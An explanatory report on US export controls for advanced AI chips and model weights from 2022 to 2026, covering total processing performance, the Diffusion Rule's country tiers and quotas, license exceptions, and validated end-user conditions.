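# From the AI Diffusion Rule to the American AI Exports Program: US policy on AI chips abroad, 2025–2026

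## Export controls on AI chips before 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales of the chips that companies use to build and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, began with sales to China. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended the license requirement worldwide. The Trump administration declined to enforce that extension, turned to promoting exports, and in November 2026 repealed it while adding its own controls.

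| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | BIS issues its first controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| October 17, 2023 | BIS releases a wider version of the controls |
| April 2024 | BIS publishes clarifications |
| December 2, 2024 | BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 15, 2025 | BIS publishes the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the Diffusion Rule) |
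| January 16, 2025 | BIS publishes a due-diligence rule for chip factories |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan and orders the American AI Exports Program |
| July 2026 | BIS eases the rules for the United Arab Emirates |
| November 16, 2026 | BIS releases the Remote Access Rule and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule |
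| November 19, 2026 | The Remote Access Rule takes effect |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the agency's own history of the rules up to January 2025. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a briefing for companies, covers the agency's later changes to them.

### How a license works

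BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress told the agency to control goods that could serve military programs threatening the United States or its allies, spread weapons of mass destruction, or undermine American foreign policy, including the protection of human rights. In the same act, Congress also told the government to preserve American leadership in science and manufacturing and to weigh the economic cost of controls. These aims conflict fairly often, and much of the argument over chips since 2022 has been about which of them a given rule serves.

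The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list sensitive goods and give each a classification code. A seller uses the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use to determine whether a sale needs an export license, which is BIS's permission for that transaction. The EAR also apply when a buyer sends the goods to another country (a reexport) or hands them to someone else in the same country (an in-country transfer), so a chip stays under American rules after its first sale.

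The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews license applications together with other agencies, and for most classes of sale it announces in advance whether it leans toward approval or denial. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless the reviewers find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant can expect a refusal and has to show why this sale is different. Case-by-case review has no declared leaning. The first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), kept case-by-case review for chipmaking equipment going to factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries. The factors it listed for that review included the level of technology, the customers and the compliance plans.

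A license exception lets any seller who meets its published conditions export without applying for a license. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created one, Notified Advanced Computing, for chips somewhat weaker than the best. Sellers needed a written purchase order and could not ship to a military user. For sales to China, they also had to notify BIS and wait 25 days while the agencies decided whether to object. In April 2024, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2024) split the exception in two. Sales that require a notice stayed under Notified Advanced Computing, and the rest moved to a new exception called Advanced Computing Authorized. BIS had expected about 3,000 notices a year under the 2023 rule, compared with some 200 additional license applications.

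Most of these measures were interim final rules, which take effect before BIS has considered public comments. Companies complained about this, and BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile the equipment being restricted.

### Chips made abroad

Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere in Asia make most advanced chips, so a control on goods leaving American ports would miss them. The foreign direct product rule can extend US controls to these chips. A chip made abroad falls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adds two conditions: the chip must exceed a performance threshold, and it must be going to a listed destination or company. A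 Taiwanese factory that makes a chip above the threshold to a Chinese firm's design therefore needs a US license to deliver it, though neither party is American. The rule is powerful because, according to BIS, exceeding the thresholds without American technology, software and tools is "extremely challenging".

Enforcing the performance threshold for AI chips depends on what a factory can find out about a chip that somebody else designed. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security told factories to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that feeds the processor) as a warning sign that they must investigate. By January 2025 it had concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the threshold. A designer could misstate a chip's performance, or have a separate packaging company combine parts that seemed to have modest performance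 into a product well above the limit.

### Total processing performance

The 2022 rule measured computing power in bits times trillions of operations per second and left "operation" undefined. After complaints that nobody could calculate it consistently, BIS adopted total processing performance (TPP) in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

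MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each such computation as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS may simply be the speed on the maker's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The speed must be the one for dense matrices, excluding any gain from skipping zeros ("sparsity").

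The last condition matters for the Nvidia H100, the standard yardstick in this debate. NVIDIA lists the main version at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity: in a technical article NVIDIA counts 256 H100s as one exaFLOP, a million trillion operations per second, of "sparse" 8-bit computing, which matches the 3,958. The dense rates are half as high, and the two bit lengths then give the same score:

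- 16-bit: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- 8-bit: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, and the slower NVL version has about 13,400. Sellers calculate the TPP of a shipment by adding up the TPP of every chip in it, according to a copy of the licensing instructions hosted by CustomsMobile. One million TPP is therefore about 63 H100s, and 100 million is about 6,300. Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same total covers fewer of them.

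TPP measures only a chip's peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory and the speed at which chips pass data to one another, both of which affect how much useful work a buyer gets.

### Training a model and running it

Buyers use these chips for two kinds of work. The first is training, in which developers create a model by passing enormous quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes many thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast links and are usually close together.

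Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, makes lighter demands on the links. A small group of chips can handle a user's question, and the operator can spread millions of questions over data centers in many places. The number of chips it needs grows with the number of users. One frontier model may need a single huge cluster to train it and then far more hardware in total, scattered around the world, to serve the public. (The boundary is a little blurred: in reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model produces a great many answers and learns from their scores, so part of the training work consists of running the model.)

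NVIDIA sells the H100 for both training and inference. It projects up to 4 times the previous generation's performance for training GPT-3 and up to 30 times for running a very large chatbot. For inference, it tells customers to look at cost per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). In April 2026 benchmarks that NVIDIA cites, an H100 ran one open model for about nine cents per million tokens and the newer B200 for about two cents, so an older chip can still serve users, but at a higher cost.

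A licensing officer cannot tell from a chip whether it will be used to train frontier models or for other work. In 2023, BIS asked industry to propose hardware that would be unsuitable for frontier training. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips with fast links among themselves but a limit of one gigabyte per second, in at least one direction, on data exchanged with anything outside the set. An ordinary H100 exchanges data with its neighbors at 900 gigabytes per second. Such a set could train small and medium models, and presumably serve users, but would be useless as a building block for a frontier training cluster. BIS suggested that it could exempt such products from the controls.

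### The October 2022 controls

BIS created two classifications in October 2022. Code 3A090 covers chips above a performance threshold, and code 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, so exporters cannot avoid the rule by shipping the chips inside servers. Sales of either to China required a license, and BIS said it would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

BIS gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls. It said Chinese forces were using advanced computing for planning and logistics, autonomous systems, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and that the state was using AI to monitor its citizens. BIS considered checking buyers one at a time inadequate because China's policy of military-civil fusion removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, which makes purely civilian customers hard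 to identify. Performance thresholds for a whole country avoid that problem but also restrict many harmless customers.

BIS received 43 comments. Some commenters expected foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, to replace American firms. BIS acknowledged the possibility but said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China did not make. Another commenter pointed out that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, which the controls barely affect. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons, but not of hypersonic missiles or the supercomputers that help design the most advanced arms. That reply is reasonable, but it justifies a control on supercomputers more easily than one on every fast chip.

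### The October 2023 controls

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that chips outside its limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and it rewrote 3A090 in two parts. Part a, for the most powerful chips, covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters, counting only the logic made with advanced transistor designs. BIS added this measure to stop buyers from replacing a few large chips with many small ones.

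A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 500 square millimeters had a density of 8, so it fell under part a even though its TPP was below 4,800. A data-center chip with the same TPP and an area of 1,000 square millimeters had a density of 4, which put it in part b, the weaker band, whose chips sellers could ship under Notified Advanced Computing. The entry did not cover chips for uses outside data centers, such as gaming, if their TPP was below 4,800.

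BIS also extended the license requirement to more countries. It sorts countries into groups, including D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile proliferation) and D:5 (a US arms embargo, as with China and Russia). The requirement now applied to all three groups, except for countries that also belong to A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier states. It covered about 40 countries, by Legal 500's count. BIS added most of the new countries to stop resale to China through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It therefore promised a presumption of approval for most sales to D:1 and D:4 countries and kept the presumption of denial for D:5 countries and Macau.

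The third change, which took effect in November 2023, required a license for sales of controlled chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, wherever the company took delivery. Public reporting had shown Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers outside China. For example, a Chinese cloud provider now needed a license to buy H100s for a data center in Europe.

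### Gaps at the end of 2024

Outside the 40 or so countries, a seller generally needed no license unless it had reason to know that a Chinese company was behind the order. Singapore and Malaysia were outside this group until November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them, citing "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Resale from there to China was illegal, but a smuggler needed little more than a shell company and a plausible address. In January 2025 BIS wrote that its controls had been effective but had "not entirely prevented" diversion, and described persistent evasion through intermediaries. It did not estimate how many chips had got through.

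Renting chips, by contrast, was mostly legal. The controls applied when chips changed hands, and a Chinese company that rented time on H100s in someone else's data center received no chips. The 2023 rule stopped Chinese-owned cloud providers from buying chips without a license, but Chinese customers could still rent them from other providers. BIS knew this, and in the same rule it asked cloud companies whether they could identify customers who were developing powerful models, and what duties to check on customers would be workable. It had no general control on rented chips until the Remote Access Rule of November 2026.

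As members of country group D:4, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could receive the weaker part b chips without notifying BIS. They complained about access to the data-center chips in part a, which they wanted in very large numbers but which the license exception did not cover. Licenses for the biggest Gulf orders came slowly in 2024 despite the presumption of approval. Some delay was probably unavoidable, since reviewers had to judge whether the chips, or computing time on them, might end up with a Chinese company. But even with the presumption, buyers planning data centers didn't know when they would get chips or how many. BIS would try to settle the quantities in the Diffusion Rule, with quotas measured in TPP.

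## The January 2025 rule: country tiers, quotas and license exceptions

At the end of 2024, sellers did not need a license to export AI chips to most of the world, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could not ration chips there. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the Diffusion Rule, extended the license requirement for the most powerful AI chips to every country, then exempted or pre-approved most of the trade. BIS meant to stop sales to embargoed countries, as before, and very large sales elsewhere to buyers who had not accepted American security conditions.

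The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Sellers had until May 15 to comply, and owners of approved data centers had until January 15, 2026, to meet the most demanding security conditions. Chips in transit on May 15 could still be delivered under the old rules if they arrived by June 16. Companies could use the new license exceptions immediately, and by January 28 exporters had filing codes for two of them, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C73* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security began counting exports toward the country quotas on January 13, four months before sellers had to comply, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

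In practice sellers never had to live with the quotas, because BIS dropped enforcement in May 2025.

### A license requirement for every country

The worldwide license requirement applied to chips in part a of code 3A090, such as the H100, and to computers containing them. The weaker chips in part b still needed a license only for export to the 40 or so countries that BIS had covered in 2023.

BIS made a matching change to the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, replacing the list of destinations with the word "worldwide". A processor made in Taiwan for a buyer in Brazil now came under the EAR.

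BIS's reasoning had shifted since 2022. The earlier controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military. BIS was now worried about clusters large enough to train a frontier model and about where companies built them. It also wanted to know who was buying the chips, since sellers who need no license tell the government very little about their customers.

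Requiring a license for every sale would have overwhelmed BIS with applications from harmless buyers. BIS estimated that the rule would add only about 800 submissions, which suggests that it expected the exceptions to cover nearly all sales. It widened an existing exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, to include every country outside the embargoed group. Powerful graphics cards for gaming and other uses outside data centers could therefore still be sold in those countries without a license.

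### Three groups of countries

BIS never used the word "tier" for its groups. Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3 are the common names.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Under BIS's criteria, a country's government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. Buyers in Tier 1 could still obtain chips in any quantity without applying for a license, after completing some paperwork.

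These criteria are vague, and BIS did not explain how it applied them to individual countries. Poland, Portugal and Greece belong to both NATO and the European Union, yet BIS left all three out of Tier 1, along with Israel, Switzerland and Singapore.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the embargoed countries in group D:5. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them and changed only the notices that sellers file for weaker chips under Notified Advanced Computing. Sellers now had to state the chip's memory bandwidth, list the buyer's approvals from the past 12 months, and say whether the chips would go into a cluster, how large it would be and who would use it. BIS expected the extra information to speed up its reviews.

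All other countries were in Tier 2. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the group at about 120 countries. The same Tier 2 terms applied to India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Iceland.

A buyer's nationality mattered as well as its location. BIS looked at where a company and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, as it had done for Chinese companies since 2023. A German subsidiary of an Indian company could not use the exception for allied buyers, even though its data center was in Germany. A company with a Chinese parent faced the presumption of denial everywhere.

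### The country quota

Sellers could still apply for an ordinary license to ship chips to a Tier 2 buyer. BIS promised to presume approval until the country's total for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million TPP, equivalent to 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each.

BIS set all its limits in TPP, but they convert to round numbers of H100s: 50,000 for a country, 1,700 for a small buyer and 40,000 for an approved company's first ceiling. The agency presumably chose the chip counts first and then converted them. The limits did not rise as chips improved, so a country that bought chips with twice the H100's TPP could have only 25,000 of them.

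The quota covered three years with no annual limits, so a country could use all of it in 2025. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count. If chips failed, were lost or moved elsewhere, their share became available again. BIS described the quota as a limit on installed computing power, but it tracked use by adding up the TPP on the licenses it granted. It promised to publish running totals on its website.

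Some smaller provisions made it harder to reserve quota without using it. A seller had to attach a purchase order or similar contract to the application, and BIS would generally license no more than the quantity on that order. The license normally lasted one year, compared with the usual four for other goods. Each application could cover only one country.

Every Tier 2 country got the same quota of 50,000 H100s. That was probably more than companies in Iceland would ever order, and about the size of one large project in India. BIS could easily have adjusted the quota for population or the size of the economy, but it was trying to limit the size of clusters, and a cluster of a given size can train the same model in a small country as in a large one. A flat quota makes some sense on that reasoning, though it also meant that the first few large buyers in a big country could use up the whole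 quota.

A government could as much as double its country's quota, to 1.58 billion TPP or about 100,000 H100s, by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. BIS did not say which laws or inspections it would accept. The State and Commerce Departments would lead the talks, and a company that wanted a larger quota for its customers could name foreign officials for BIS to contact. The regulation's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty on publication day.

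Once a country reached its limit, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial". This was firmer than the "presumption of denial" for China, though the difference would probably have been small in practice. BIS set no figures for the years after 2027. It planned to review the quotas every year with the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, and the existing policy would continue until the agencies changed the regulation.

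The quota limited only the chips that arrived under individual licenses. Chips that came through other routes did not count toward it, though those routes had their own limits, most of which applied to the buyer. The rule did not cap the total computing power in a Tier 2 country, although Digital Policy Alert describes it as capping exports to the 120 or so countries in that tier, and most people understood it that way.

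### Exceptions for allied companies, small orders and factories

The license exception **Artificial Intelligence Authorization** covered buyers located in Tier 1 countries whose headquarters and ultimate parent were also in Tier 1 countries. The buyer signed a single certificate for all its purchases. In it, the buyer promised that, without permission from BIS, it would not pass the chips to anyone outside Tier 1, use them for purposes the EAR prohibit, or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller sent the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving 253 million TPP in total, or about 16,000 H100s.

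The **Low Processing Performance** exception covered small orders anywhere outside Tier 3. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. To stop large buyers from splitting their orders, BIS applied the limit to the ultimate parent company and its subsidiaries together, and counted shipments from all sellers. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit. The seller had to ship directly, without a distributor, and send BIS the certificate within 30 days. For a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), the seller had to notify BIS in advance.

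The yearly limit of 1,700 H100s per buyer was enough for a university, a hospital group or a start-up. BIS put no limit on the number of buyers, so thirty unrelated companies in one country could together receive about 51,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the country's entire quota for three years. That did not worry BIS much, since 1,700 chips are far too few to train a frontier model. It would be a problem if the thirty companies were fronts for one buyer, and BIS depended on certificates and notices to catch that.

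The **Advanced Compute Manufacturing** exception covered supply chains. Chips pass through several countries on their way into finished servers, and exporters would otherwise have needed a license at each border under the worldwide requirement. The exception let private companies outside Tier 3 receive chips, without a license, to develop, make or store products, provided that the final customers were also outside Tier 3. The recipients could not use the chips to train AI models. Companies that a foreign government owned outright or controlled did not qualify. Each factory or warehouse had to keep records of chips coming in and going out, and update them at least every six months. BIS did not limit the number of chips.

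### Universal and national validated end users

Large data centers had separate routes under the validated end user program, in which BIS approves some foreign buyers in advance so that their suppliers don't have to apply for a license each time they send chips. BIS has long run this program and opened it to data centers in October 2024. The Diffusion Rule divided the data-center program into a universal and a national version. In both, the company that owned the chips applied, even if someone else owned the building or supplied the guards.

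Only companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 could get universal status. BIS committed to deciding on complete applications within 30 days, and one approval let a company build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3. The company then had to notify BIS 180 days before chips went to a new site and 60 days before it moved chips between countries.

In exchange the company accepted limits on the location of its AI computing power, by which BIS meant the total TPP of all the part a chips that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned:

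- At least 75 percent had to stay in Tier 1 countries.
- No single country outside Tier 1 could have more than 7 percent.
- An American company also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

A company that wanted to use its whole 25 percent allowance outside Tier 1 had to spread it over at least four countries, because no single country could receive more than 7 percent. An American company that used the whole allowance could place at most another 25 percent in allied countries. Because the limits were shares, a company could expand abroad as long as it also expanded at home.

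National status covered one country at a time. Companies from any country outside Tier 3 could apply, and a company that wanted data centers in three countries needed three approvals. BIS set a ceiling on the computing power that each national validated end user could have in each country, and raised it on a fixed schedule:

| Period | Ceiling per company and country (TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
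|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 million | 60,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266 million | 80,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2,690 million | 170,000 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,482 million | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
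| All of 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The figures are cumulative, so a company with 40,000 H100s in early 2025 could add 20,000 in the next quarter. BIS meant the ceiling to stay about 12 months behind the clusters it expected frontier developers to need. It did not limit the number of national validated end users in a country. Five of them in one country could together have had 1.6 million H100s by 2027, while other companies there that had not applied would have shared a quota of 50,000.

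BIS intended that contrast, writing that the country quotas would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validation. The quotas were for buyers who had made few commitments to the US government, and a company with serious plans had good reason to apply for validation.

Whether a Tier 2 company could get national status depended partly on its government. BIS wrote in one place that it "may" seek assurances from the host government before approving an application, but the program's conditions required an arrangement between the two governments. The company could lose its status if either government ended the arrangement. A Tier 2 company could therefore meet every technical condition and still have to wait for its government. BIS set no deadline for deciding on national applications.

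### Conditions on approved data centers

BIS attached 19 paragraphs of conditions to validated status. Most applied to both universal and national applicants, and BIS could add conditions for a national applicant depending on the country.

Several requirements concerned the company itself. An applicant needed a good record, or at least a credible plan, on security, export compliance and human rights. It could have no ties, including joint research, with the military and intelligence bodies that the EAR restrict as end users. It had to show that nobody in a Tier 3 country could control or influence it, and to report ownership stakes and loans from Tier 3 investors, except for very small holdings in companies listed mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange.

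Even foreign applicants had to follow the American rules on outbound investment in sensitive technology. They also had to end their dependence on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, and on equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission considers a security risk, such as Huawei's. The last condition could have been the most expensive for operators in countries where Huawei had built much of the network.

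The conditions for the data center and its staff were detailed:

- The site had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, along with some additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.
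- The owner needed software and hardware that could detect tampering, and a plan for preventing anyone from seizing the chips.
- The owner had to agree on a security plan with the supplier for chips in transit, check the inventory on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. Old chips needed a disposal procedure that others could verify.
- People with unescorted access had to pass vetting. The owner was to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, or for an organization on certain US sanctions lists. Former employees of other Tier 3 companies needed additional checks.
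- The owner had to keep the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them, so that a thief could not copy them quickly.

The largest American cloud companies already ran services at FedRAMP High for the US government, though not necessarily in their foreign data centers. A local operator in a Tier 2 country would usually have had to start from scratch and find one of the assessors experienced in certifying such services. BIS gave applicants until January 15, 2026, a year after publication, to meet the conditions on site security, cybersecurity and staff vetting.

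BIS also barred approved companies from training the most advanced models outside Tier 1, or renting out chips to companies from outside Tier 1 for such training, without permission. Approved companies could run finished models and rent out chips for that purpose. Owners had to make sure nobody used their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection, or for the military and intelligence services of a Tier 3 country.

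Approved companies had to send inventory reports every January 15 and July 15, and national ones had to include a list of their current customers. Every February 1 and August 1 they had to send BIS a fuller account of the chips in each facility, including chips that had failed, disappeared or changed hands. They had to keep records for five years and accept on-site reviews. If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its approved status and cut off its supply of chips.

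National applicants also had to explain how they could verify that chips were still in the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times" to secure servers nearby. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a machine that answers a server in Warsaw within a few thousandths of a second cannot be in Beijing. Most other conditions depended mainly on the owner's honesty or an inspector's visit.

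### A local company orders 20,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company headquartered in Poland wants 20,000 H100s for a data center near Warsaw in 2025. At 15,832 TPP each, the order comes to about 317 million TPP.

The exception for small orders covers only 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 of these chips. At that rate the company would need almost 12 years to fill its data center.

Its supplier can instead apply for a license, attaching the purchase order. The order would use 40 percent of Poland's quota of 790 million TPP. If other buyers haven't used much of the quota, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of approval. If approved, the supplier has about a year to deliver.

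A second buyer's order of the same size would bring the total to 633 million TPP, or 80 percent of the quota. A third would exceed the limit, since the remaining 157 million TPP is enough for only about 9,900 chips. BIS did not say whether it would license part of that order, but it would refuse anything above the limit. The Polish government could then seek a larger quota by offering assurances to Washington. A full increase would raise the quota to 1.58 billion TPP, enough for about five such orders.

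The quota runs out sooner with newer chips. If each chip had twice the H100's TPP, the first company's 20,000 chips would use 80 percent of the quota, and a second order of the same size would not fit.

The company could also apply to become a national validated end user. Even in the first quarter of 2025 the ceiling was 633 million TPP, twice what the company needs, and by 2027 it could have had 320,000 H100s in Poland. BIS used a hypothetical "company ABC" to explain that chips received under license before validation count toward the host country's quota, while chips received after validation count toward the company's own allocation. If the first Polish company obtained validation before it bought its chips, the whole quota would remain available for others. Validation requires meeting a long list of security conditions and, probably, an agreement between Warsaw and Washington, so a company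 in a hurry would choose the license.

### An American cloud company builds in the same country

Now suppose that an American cloud company wants to put 20,000 H100s in Poland, and that its chips worldwide, including the new ones, add up to 500,000 H100s, or about 7.9 billion TPP. It applies for universal status once, and the approval covers all its sites. Its limits are then:

- at least 250,000 H100s in the United States;
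- no more than 125,000 in all countries outside Tier 1;
- no more than 35,000 in any one of those countries.

The Polish data center would hold 4 percent of the company's computing power, which is within the 7 percent limit. The company would need no license but would have to notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment. Its chips would not count against Poland's quota, so it could build even if local companies had used the quota up. It could run its models there for Polish customers, but it could not train a frontier model there without permission.

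The company would soon reach the limit if it expanded. A site with 40,000 H100s would hold 8 percent, so the company would need at least 571,000 chips worldwide before it could build one. It could not avoid the limit by having a Polish partner operate the chips. BIS required the operator of a universal validated end user's chips to have universal status too, and companies headquartered in Poland could not apply for it. The partner could own the building or provide security, but it would have to certify the conditions it was responsible for.

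The percentage limits favored the largest companies. An American cloud provider with 50,000 H100s in total could place only 3,500 of them in Poland under universal status, and it would need about 286,000 worldwide for the same 20,000-chip site to fall within the limit. It could instead apply for national status, which had a fixed ceiling, or its supplier could apply for an ordinary license.

The rule does not make clear whether the quota applied to American companies seeking ordinary licenses for chips in Tier 2 countries. In one paragraph, BIS promised a presumption of approval for sales to companies based in Tier 1 and did not mention a quota. In the next, it applied the quota to sales "to or within" Tier 2 countries, which would include an American company's data center in Poland. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the quota as applying to buyers based outside Tier 1. An American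 company that had not become a validated end user might therefore have had to compete with Polish companies for the 50,000 chips.

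## The January 2025 control on model weights

Limits on chips do not stop a foreign company from running a model that someone else trained. The Diffusion Rule therefore also contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS created a new classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of AI models trained with 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) or more mathematical operations. BIS never enforced this control and later repealed it with the rest of the rule.

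BIS saw the weights as the part of a model that is hardest to replace. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, and a competent team can work out much of the rest. Without the weights, the code produces gibberish, and a team would have to repeat the training to create new ones. Developers also build in safeguards that stop a chatbot from, for example, helping someone design a biological weapon, and these safeguards are easier to remove for a person who holds the weights.

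Weights are also much easier to smuggle than chips, since a thief can copy a file and send it anywhere instantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the example of a terrorist group that obtains an advanced model's weights and permanently gains the model's full capabilities. A single leak could give a group that access, so BIS wanted to examine every recipient.

The control did not apply to using a model over a network. A company in Brazil could still send questions to an American model running on the developer's computers, and BIS counted on this access to spread the benefits of AI while the weights stayed in a few secure places.

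### Who could receive controlled weights

Exporters needed a license to send controlled weights to any country. The only license exception was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, which also covered chips for allied buyers on different terms. Under this exception, a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent in Tier 1 could receive weights anywhere outside Tier 3 if the storage site met BIS's conditions on physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. The site's owner did not have to be a validated end user. The conditions applied in allied countries too, so an American developer that kept a copy of its model in London had to meet them.

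For companies based elsewhere, BIS would review license applications under a presumption of denial. An American cloud company could store its own model in its data center near Warsaw, but a Polish bank that wanted a copy on its own servers could expect a refusal, even if those servers were in Germany.

BIS described this policy inconsistently. In one passage of the rule's introduction, it said it would apply a presumption of denial to every application, but the regulation limits that presumption to recipients based outside Tier 1. A Tier 1 company would rarely have needed a license anyway, except perhaps for a storage site that did not meet the security conditions.

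US export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in Tier 1, so an Indian engineer at a California laboratory could work on its models without a license.

Weights that stayed in the United States did not need a license, but BIS warned cloud companies about customers who might take them abroad. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the main case, in which the American subsidiary of a company based outside Tier 1 rents computing power in the United States, trains a model above the threshold and collects the weights. A cloud provider that hands over the weights without asking where they are going could be liable if the subsidiary then sends them to its parent without a license.

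### How BIS counted operations

The count included pre-training, which is the main training run, and all later training, such as fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task). It left out the work of collecting and cleaning data. The Bureau of Industry and Security illustrated the method with a single layer of a model that has N weights. Passing one piece of data forward through the layer takes N multiply-accumulate computations, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the weights, takes 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

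operations = 6 × N × D

The same formula gives a rough estimate for a whole language model if D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that Meta trained it with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion to reach the threshold with a model of that size.

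At peak 16-bit speed (989.5 trillion operations per second each), 50,000 H100s would take about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations, or 70 days if they averaged a third of that speed. At the slower speed, a buyer with 1,700 H100s, the yearly limit for small orders, would need more than five years. But a company that secured a Tier 2 country's entire quota could have trained a model above the threshold. It apparently would not have needed a license for the weights if it ran the model itself at home, because 4E091 covered sending weights to someone, not creating them. BIS could have closed this gap with conditions on the chip licenses.

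Distillation was a harder problem. A developer trains a small model on the output of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. BIS barred counting the same operation twice.

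Suppose a laboratory trains a small model with 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text generated by its own closed model, which took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's count is then at least 2.1 × 10^26, so its weights come under the control, while those of a competitor's equally good model, trained with 10^25 operations on web pages, do not. The rule makes sense as a precaution, since distillation would otherwise be an easy way around the threshold, but it makes the count a less reliable measure of a model's ability. It would also have been hard to follow for a company that trained on the output of a rival's chatbot, because developers seldom disclose how many operations they used.

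### Models trained outside the United States

BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule for weights. It treated a data center as a kind of factory, with chips as major components and weights as the product. The weights of any closed model above the threshold were subject to the EAR if they were produced with advanced AI chips that were themselves subject to the EAR, wherever the data center was.

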